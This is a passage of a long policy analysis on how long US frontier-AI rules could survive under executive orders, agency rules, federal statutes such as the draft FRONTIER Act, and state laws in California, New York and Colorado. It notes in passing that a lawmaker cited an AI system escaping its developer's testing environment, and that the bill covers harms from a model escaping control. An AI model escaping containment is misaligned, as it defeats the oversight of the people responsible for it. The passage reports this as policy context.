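The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, after the look-back window had opened. Even if officials had finished the rule by December, the new Congress could have rejected it by simple majority and barred a similar one. Officials would have had to finish within about nine months of Biden's order to avoid the window. EPA took about a year just to get from its 2023 proposal to the published power plant rule.

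The Defense Production Act requires at least 30 days of public comment on most rules, so if the department had finished its rule in time, an open repeal would have taken months at least, and perhaps as long as the power plant repeal. Until the repeal took effect, companies would have had a legal duty to report, and cautious ones would probably have kept doing so. Officials would also have had to explain in public why the government no longer needed to know about the largest training runs. That would have been awkward in early 2026, when the White House was becoming worried about what new models could do to computer networks.

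But the administration could have stopped enforcing the rule on its first day, and it is hard to see who would have sued. States can sue over power plants because pollution harms their residents. The reports on AI models went to the government, so the government itself would have lost the most when it stopped asking for them. A rule that made companies publish some test results would give outsiders a better case, since courts sometimes count it as an injury when people are denied information the law entitles them to.

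The Defense Production Act would also have limited what a rule could require. A court would probably have upheld a reporting requirement, although Congress has to renew most of the act every few years. A rule requiring a license to train or release a frontier model would have been far more vulnerable. Opponents would have argued that a 1950 law doesn't clearly authorize licensing a new industry, and after *West Virginia v. EPA* they would have had a good chance of winning.

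Over several changes of party, a rule may even be in effect for less time than an order. Suppose two parties alternate in the White House for T years each. The party in favor takes m years to make a rule, and the other takes u years to repeal it. In each cycle of 2T years, the rule is in effect for T − m + u years, while an order issued on one inauguration day and revoked on the next party's is in effect for T years. The rule is in effect longer only if repealing it takes longer than making it.

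Biden's power plant rule took effect about 3.5 years into his term, and its repeal took effect about 1.8 years into Trump's. If the parties alternated every four years, a rule on that schedule would be in effect for 2.3 of every eight years, compared with four for an executive order. If the agency finished the rule in 18 months and the repeal took just as long, the rule would be in effect for 4.3 years. Both estimates are rough, because EPA was unusually slow while it waited for the Supreme Court, and the 2019 repeal also took well over two years.

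Orders and rules work better together. If an order requires testing from the first day and a rule takes over before the term ends, the policy is in effect for T + u years, or 5.8 out of eight using the power plant figures. This works only if the president can lawfully impose the duty by order until then, as Biden did with reports under the Defense Production Act, and if the agency finishes the rule before the look-back window opens. If the president takes office in January 2029, the agency would probably have to publish the final rule by early summer 2032.

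## Federal statute: hard to repeal, easier to hollow out

A statute written for frontier AI would settle the legal doubts about rules based on the Defense Production Act, and it would be much harder to repeal than a rule or an executive order. To repeal a statute, a president needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. But presidents and narrow majorities in Congress have several ways to stop a statute from working without repealing it, and they used most of them in 2025.

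### Why statutes last

A bill becomes law if both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can also prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 senators vote to end it. Political scientists call each place where someone can block a bill a veto point. Supporters of a new law have to get past all of them, and so does anyone who later wants to repeal it.

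Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) models how the filibuster and the veto protect existing law. Applied to AI regulation, the model ranks senators from 1, the most in favor of regulating, to 100, the least, and assumes that each votes for any change that brings the law closer to what they want. A bill to weaken the law needs 60 votes, so it has to win over senator 41. A bill to strengthen it has to win over senator 60. If the law lies between what those two senators want, neither bill can pass. If the president vetoes the weakening bill, its sponsors need 67 votes and have to win over senator 34.

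Repeal normally takes 60 Senate votes, and no party has held that many seats since early 2010, so it normally needs votes from both parties. But the 60-vote threshold is only a Senate practice that a simple majority can abolish, as both parties have already done for nominations.

Veto points protect whatever happens when Congress does nothing. A statutory requirement that developers report accidents stays in force until Congress agrees to end it, but a testing center that needs new money every year gets none until Congress agrees to provide it. A long-term AI plan usually needs both, so the veto points that protect the reporting requirement can also leave the center without funding.

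### How a statute stops working

Budget reconciliation is a procedure for bills that change federal spending or revenue. The Senate can debate such a bill for only 20 hours, so opponents can't filibuster it, and 50 senators can pass it with the vice president's vote. In Krehbiel's ranking, a president's party that wants to weaken a law through reconciliation has to win over senator 51 instead of senator 41.

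The Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions from a reconciliation bill that have no effect on the budget or a merely incidental one. The rule would probably protect a bare duty to test AI models from repeal through reconciliation, but might not protect the fine for ignoring it. In 2017 Congress used reconciliation to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero, but left the requirement in the statute. The budget law of July 2025 did the same to the fines for carmakers that miss federal fuel economy standards.

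Congress can also take back money by simple majority if the president proposes it. In July 2025 it canceled $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The corporation announced within weeks that it was shutting down, though Congress had not repealed the 1967 act that created it.

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it tried to protect the bureau's funding by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. This protection depended on having a director who wanted to spend the money. In February 2025, a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress used reconciliation to lower the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent.

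A president can also decline to enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The Senate vote was 79–18, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the order repeatedly until a sale closed a year later. Few technology laws have had broader support in Congress, yet app stores and hosting companies kept serving TikTok because the attorney general had assured them in writing that they faced no liability.

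### Commissioners the president can fire

For most of the last century, Congress usually protected a regulator from the president by putting it under a commission whose members served fixed terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had five members, no more than three from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

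Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without claiming any such cause. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on his power to remove her was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must be accountable to the president and removable by him. In the Court's view, executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court.

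The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that a president can now fire the other party's commissioners and leave their seats empty. The FTC has had only Republican members since Trump fired its two Democrats. In a separate case on the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, citing its distinct history.

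An AI regulator that licensed developers or fined them would clearly fall under the ruling. A body that only tested models and published the results might have a better, though still untested, argument for independence, because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power.

Congress still controls how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These requirements are good at preventing rash decisions, but a plan for steady oversight needs the agency to keep acting. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

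The ruling does help a president who wants more oversight. If one administration fills an AI commission with commissioners who do nothing, the next can replace them on its first day. The policy would then change with the party in the White House, as it does with executive orders.

### The Inflation Reduction Act as a test

President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, on 16 August 2022. Democrats passed it through reconciliation without a Republican vote, 51–50 in the Senate and 220–207 in the House. Its main tools were tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories, many meant to last into the 2030s. The Democrats who wrote it expected those who benefited from the money to defend the law. By most counts, roughly three-quarters of the manufacturing investment that followed went to districts with Republican representatives.

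The law's drafters were counting on policy feedback. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major reforms after Congress had passed them. Airline deregulation lasted. After 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes around hubs, new competitors arrived, and Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares. Soon the regulator was gone and the industry could not easily go back. The 1986 tax reform closed loopholes to pay for lower rates, but it left the lobbyists and committees in place, and Congress opened new loopholes. In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts if it breaks up the alliances behind the old policy and people make investments they would lose if it were reversed.

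The clean energy credits seemed to be gaining Republican support. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him not to repeal them early, arguing that this would undermine projects already under construction. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a similar letter, and four Republican senators wrote one the following month.

On 22 May 2025, the House passed its budget bill, which made deep cuts to the credits, by 215 votes to 214. Any one of the letter's signers who voted for the bill could have defeated it by voting no. The Senate softened some of the cuts, giving wind and solar developers an extra year to start construction, and passed the bill 51–50. The House then accepted the Senate's version 218–214, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

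| Credit | Under the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New wind and solar farms | Into the 2030s | Construction had to start by 4 July 2026, or the project must be running by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and energy storage | Into the 2030s | Full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033, then shrinking to nothing after 2035 |
| Electric cars, up to $7,500 each | To the end of 2032 | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
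| Home solar panels | To the end of 2034 | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
| Clean hydrogen | Construction starting by the end of 2032 | Construction starting by the end of 2027 |
| Factories for batteries and solar parts | To the end of 2032 | Mostly kept, with limits on ties to China |
| Factories for wind turbine parts | To the end of 2032 | Ends after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Construction starting by the end of 2032 | Kept, and raised for some uses |
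| Biofuels and other clean fuels | To the end of 2027 | Extended to the end of 2029 |

Congress's estimators projected that the cuts would save roughly $500 billion over ten years. Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten the test for whether a wind or solar project had started construction, so the executive branch narrowed what Congress had left in place.

The parts of the 2022 law that relied on officials to hand out money fared worse, and sooner. Trump paused the law's grants on his first day back in office, and in March 2025 the EPA canceled $20 billion in awards for clean energy lending, months before Congress voted on changing the law. The tax credits survived until that vote because companies claim them on their tax returns, which doesn't require any official to support the policy.

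### How long supporters take to appear

The credits had less than three years to build support before Congress cut them. A battery factory can take that long to build, and many of the jobs that Republicans were expected to defend were still construction jobs or had only been forecast. The Treasury didn't finish its rules for the hydrogen credit until 17 days before Trump's second inauguration.

The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law Obama signed in 2010, had more time. Its main benefits began in 2014, and a Republican attempt to repeal much of it failed in the Senate in July 2017 by 49 votes to 51. By then about 20 million people had gained coverage, and some had been using it for three and a half years. The comparison suggests counting a law's age from when its benefits begin rather than from when it is signed.

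Time alone doesn't protect a federal benefit, though. Wind farms, many of them in Republican states, had been collecting a federal credit since 1992, but the July 2025 law ended it sooner for them than for nuclear plants that nobody had started to build. The credits that fared best went to industries with long-standing Republican allies, such as ethanol, oil companies with carbon capture projects, and nuclear power. The credits' defenders never got to vote on them separately, because the same bill extended the 2017 tax cuts, which they wanted more. Even the Affordable Care Act was less secure in a package than it had been in 2017, when the Senate voted on health care by itself. The July 2025 law cut Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes that the act had expanded, by roughly $900 billion over ten years.

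A law on testing AI models would start with fewer supporters than either. It would impose immediate costs on a few rich companies, while its main benefit would be preventing accidents. Congress repealed a major health benefit, the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, after 17 months because of this sort of imbalance. The act charged older people a new premium before most of its benefits began.

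### AI bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. It came closest to authorizing the federal testing center in 2024, when committees in both chambers approved bills to do so, but neither bill became law. The center, now called CAISI, has therefore depended on successive commerce secretaries wanting to keep it.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had sponsored the 2024 House bill, tried again with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the draft would have established CAISI in statute, authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal government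 scale. It would also have written into law the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, also describes the draft as an attempt to codify existing programs.

The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and hire CAISI-licensed auditors to check that they followed it and that it was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would have preempted state laws aimed at AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

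DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. If Trump had signed the draft at the end of 2026, they would have ended in late 2029, during the next president's first year, without a vote to repeal them.

On 23 July the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill with no expiry date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Carson's group, ARI, was more favorable than in June but still wanted changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*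 (2026).

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as developers get bigger. Every developer of such models would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to keep judging whether its precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally.

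In September 2025, other members of Congress made quite different proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing of advanced models by the Energy Department, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that get in their way. Neither proposal has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, although the House had passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs the day before. That month, LegiScan's page on the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925* (2026), listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

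AI provisions often become law inside the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The 2018 export control act and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 both passed this way. The 2020 act coordinates federal research and supplies the definition of AI that the FRONTIER Act uses. Trump vetoed the defense bill that included it, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The defense act of December 2025 created a Pentagon committee to study very advanced AI, but only until the end of 2027.

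Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House and a Senate committee had approved versions of the next defense bill by mid-October 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to use the bill to limit the Pentagon's own AI systems. Defense bills are better suited to that than to regulating private developers, which falls to other committees that protect their jurisdiction.

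### What could end without repeal

If either Obernolte-Trahan proposal became law, repealing it would take a House majority, 60 Senate votes and a president's signature. The proposals differ much more in which parts could fail even without a repeal.

| Provision | Expiry date | How it could fail without repeal |
|---|---|---|
| June draft: frameworks, reports and licensed audits | After three years | Congress does nothing |
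| June draft: CAISI | None, but money authorized only for 2027–2029 | Congress appropriates little, or the commerce secretary picks a director who does little |
| June draft: preemption | After three years | Congress does nothing |
| FRONTIER Act: frameworks, reports and yearly audits | None | Nobody sues violators, or Congress cuts the fines to zero through reconciliation |
| FRONTIER Act: assessments by licensed verifiers | None | The Commerce Department licenses no verifier |
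| FRONTIER Act: computing threshold | None | The Commerce Department raises it |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The commerce secretary lets them lapse |
| FRONTIER Act: preemption | None | Officials have no way to switch it off |

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits are fairly robust. They become compulsory a year after enactment, any competent and independent firm can do them, and developers have to publish a summary. The assessments by licensed verifiers are fragile, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one that can take on a client. A department that disliked the law could keep delaying the first license, and the most demanding part of the act would never take effect.

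The federal attorney general's inaction ruined enforcement of the TikTok law. Under the bill, state attorneys general who opt in can act even if the federal attorney general doesn't. They can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day or ask a court to order developers to comply. The power to seek court orders matters because Congress can't remove it through reconciliation as easily as it can remove a fine.

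But the states' power has two weak points. First, states opt in under regulations that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security may write but doesn't have to. Without those regulations, a court might have to decide whether states can opt in at all. Second, if the federal attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case has to wait, so an administration friendly to a developer could take over a strong case and settle it cheaply.

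The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, so the bill omits one of the few checks that survived *Slaughter*. It also leaves out CAISI and the $100 million a year. Its sponsors describe it as part of their broader framework, so a separate bill could still include those clauses.

The emergency powers bind the president as well. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other official, "including the President," could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. If officials had such a risk in mind when they forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, they would have needed this procedure instead of export controls. The same would apply to a president who wanted to use the Defense Production Act as in *AI 2027*. Each final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new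 finding. That limit is sensible for an emergency power, but it makes the power unsuitable for a long moratorium, because a ten-year halt would take about forty renewals by secretaries whom the president can fire.

Preemption is the most durable clause in the bill. It would take effect immediately, a year before most of the duties on developers, and it needs no budget, staff or willing official, since a company can raise it in court whenever a state tries to enforce a conflicting law. A hostile administration could therefore neglect the federal duties while states remained unable to replace them. Developers would also have much more reason to defend preemption than the rest of the bill.

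### After the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the result could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before then.

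Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. They will need Republican votes in the Senate even to pass a bill. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. A law that passes in 2027 or 2028 will probably be weaker than most Democrats want. But if Republicans help write it and a Republican president signs it, a later Republican president will have less reason to attack it, an advantage the climate law lacked.

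For two years, control of both chambers also lets Democrats block hostile reconciliation bills and funding cancellations. They gain no comparable control over enforcement, staffing or dismissals, which remain with Trump until January 2029.

Timing may be the bigger difficulty. Suppose Trump signed the FRONTIER Act in July 2027. Safety frameworks and yearly audits would be due by July 2028. The Commerce Department would have until January 2028 to write the licensing rules, and if it licensed a verifier three months later, the largest developers would have to hire one by April 2029. By then the next president would have been in office for three months. The verifiers would have the clearest financial interest in defending the law, but they might not have any compulsory clients when a new administration decides what to do with it. In 2025, Trump and a Republican Congress took only 165 days from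 the inauguration to cut the clean energy credits.

### Could a statute freeze a mistake?

A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. When Congress wrote the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, storage was expensive and people downloaded their email, so the act let investigators obtain messages without a search warrant if they had been left on a server for more than 180 days. People later began to keep years of email online. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never took up the bill. The 180-day rule is still in the statute, although courts and the Justice Department have limited its effect.

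The objection is serious because AI changes faster than email did. It applies most strongly to numbers and lists written into a statute. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons or a model escaping control. If the worst danger were slower or more diffuse, officials would have to wait for another act of Congress.

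The sponsors foresaw part of this problem, so the under secretary must review the computing threshold at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, but can only raise it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall below 10^26 operations, and the government will have no power to bring them back under the law. Congress could fix this now by letting officials move the threshold in either direction within limits. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would be wise to grant that power expressly.

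A sunset date is the other usual remedy, because it forces Congress to reconsider the law. Congress has repeatedly renewed the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies, because the agencies fight hard for it. But a law with less powerful supporters can lapse even if few people object to it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies warn one another about attacks without risking antitrust suits, lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Roll Call reported the following June that a long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

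## State law: independent of the president but exposed to Congress and the courts

California and New York have passed the kind of AI law that Congress is still debating. A president can't veto or revoke a state law, and can't fire the state attorney general who enforces it. But Congress can override the law, and a court can strike it down.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, count one state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Few of them concerned frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first state statute written specifically for frontier models, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*.

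### How one state can bind a national company

A state's laws apply to companies that do business there, even if their headquarters are elsewhere. California has about 39 million people, and several of the leading AI developers are based there. A carmaker can build a separate car for states outside California, but an AI developer is unlikely to train a separate model for them, because a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

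Disclosure rules have effects outside the state even more easily. If California makes a company publish its safety plan online, people in Texas can read it too. Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have been counting on this reach, since his signing statement presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

A small state has less power, because a company can threaten to leave.

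### How the federal government can stop a state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. Congress can therefore preempt a state law by passing a statute that expressly overrides it or conflicts with it. A federal agency can also preempt state law through a rule, but only if a statute gives it the authority.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, several large news outlets reported that he had blocked them. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) points out that the order instructs federal employees, and that its text says the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

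Opponents can also challenge a state law in court even when no federal statute conflicts with it. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and judges have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 lets California regulate work done in Texas.

The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court upheld the ban, which applied equally to farmers inside and outside California. But most of the justices left room to challenge a law whose burden on commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Techdirt also sees a political risk in the argument,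 because a broad win for the Justice Department could also undo Republican states' laws on social media and age checks.

Free speech may be a stronger ground for challenging disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the state was probably compelling them to speak on contested questions. SB 53 requires companies to write about catastrophic risk, which is closer to ordinary product safety, but a developer could still argue that the state is forcing it to give an opinion.

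The federal government can also use funding to put pressure on states. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the grant's purpose. Congress controls spending, so a president who adds his own conditions can lose in court, as Trump did in the 2018 sanctuary cities case.

A threat to withhold federal money matters more to some states than to others. The December 2025 order targeted a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. California's share was about $1.9 billion over several years, and its state budget is more than $300 billion a year. West Virginia's share was about $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its annual general revenue budget. The order reached only the money left over after building networks, so either state would have lost less than its full share, but the threat was still much more serious for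 West Virginia.

### What California and New York require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold, but SB 53 also counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties.

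A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it judges whether its models could cause a catastrophe and what it does about that risk. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. This last duty could be especially useful because the public usually can't see a model that a company hasn't released.

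All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act also bars retaliation against employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. She had already agreed with legislators to change it, and complained that it put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law much closer to California's. They also removed the bill's most demanding clause,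 a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they delayed enforcement until January 2027.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
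| Heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review every year | Publish and follow |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Hochul announced in December 2025 |
| Rules and definitions | Mostly fixed by the legislature | Department of Financial Services can write rules |

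Neither state requires a license, and the fines are small. California's maximum fine equals 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on their models and disclose incidents, but the section on fines covers only large developers.

SB 53 makes a large developer's promises legally binding, because the developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer writes that framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

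The two states update their laws differently. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, so it can respond faster to new models. A future governor could also use that power to relax the rules without the legislature's approval.

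SB 53 includes a safeguard against changes in federal policy. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers report incidents under a federal system instead of the state's, if the federal system is at least as strict. If that system later becomes weaker, the office must withdraw its approval, and developers must again report under state law. The state law would therefore serve as a backup without making companies report twice in the meantime.

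Under another, more worrying clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A hostile administration might try to get around the law without an act of Congress by writing contracts that prevent companies from complying, though courts would probably read "strictly" narrowly.

### Colorado changes its mind

State legislatures can reverse themselves without any federal action. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people, such as those about hiring and lending. On the day he signed it, Governor Jared Polis publicly invited legislators to revise it.

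Colorado's AI law was supposed to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 a special session of the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that it also drops the bias audits. Companies still have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. The privacy group EPIC objects that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

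The original law was replaced before it applied to anyone. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers from its passage to its replacement, so party turnover can't explain the change. Businesses had complained about the cost from the start, and the governor agreed with much of their complaint. A plan that depends on state law therefore has to account for industry pressure, even in a state where one party almost always wins.

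Relying on several states would help. If each state's law has an independent chance s of lasting ten years, and Congress has a chance c of preempting all of them, the chance that at least one of k laws survives is (1 − c)(1 − (1 − s)^k). If s is 0.7 and c is 0.4, that chance is 0.42 with one state, 0.55 with two and 0.58 with three. Adding more states cannot raise it above 0.6, because one act of Congress would preempt every state's law. One surviving law may be nearly enough for disclosure, since everyone can read what companies publish.

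The states' laws aren't really independent of each other. New York copied much of California's text, which makes compliance cheaper for developers but means that a court ruling against one law would also endanger the other.

### The moratorium that failed

Congress came close to preempting these laws in 2025, before either was enacted. The House version of the budget bill that cut the clean energy credits would also have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. To get the moratorium past the Byrd rule, its Senate sponsors made it a condition of new broadband funding, so a state could in theory regulate AI if it gave up the money.

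Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general objected to it, according to EPIC, though Polis supported it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support because she worried that it would still weaken protections for children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

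That vote makes state laws look safer than they are. The compromise had already collapsed and the outcome was clear, so senators who favored preemption had little reason to vote for a provision that would lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed.

More recent proposals, including the three-year preemption draft of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state law. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Supporters of oversight would get much more from this than from a bare moratorium, provided that later administrations enforce the federal rules. It is also more likely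 to win Democratic votes, so the chance of preemption may have risen since 2025, even though the 99–1 vote looked decisive.

### The December 2025 order and the courts

Trump signed his order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and threatened states with the loss of broadband money and other grants. The White House promised to leave alone laws that protect children, protect consumers or prevent fraud.

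Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The order had singled out Colorado's law, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes, and the federal government first went to court over that law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April, arguing that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred views into their products. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, objecting in part to an exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it said authorized unequal treatment.

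Three days later a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the law. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to the stay while legislators finished their rewrite, so the ruling was less of a federal victory than it sounds. The replacement that Polis signed in May left out the provision the department had challenged. Federal pressure may have affected that choice, but according to a legal analysis on LexBlog, legislators had begun revising the law well before the order.

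Accounts differ on whether this was the task force's work. LexBlog credits it with the case, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention it. In mid-June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) still found no sign that the White House had carried out its threats to sue a state or withhold money. ABC may not have counted the Colorado case because the department joined a company's lawsuit rather than starting its own. The department's complaint against Colorado left out the interstate commerce argument that the December order had listed first.

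xAI also brought a case of its own against Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with fines of $500,000 per violation. The company relied on the First Amendment. A federal judge refused on 4 September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

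Neither case settles how far the Constitution lets states regulate AI, and neither involved SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those two laws are less exposed to the complaint about Colorado because they don't require developers' models to give particular answers.

The December order is also an executive order, so the next president can end the task force and the funding threats by revoking it. A court ruling won by the task force would be much harder to undo. If the Supreme Court accepted a broad version of the interstate commerce argument, for example, the ruling would limit states under every later president unless Congress authorized them to regulate.

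### What states did next

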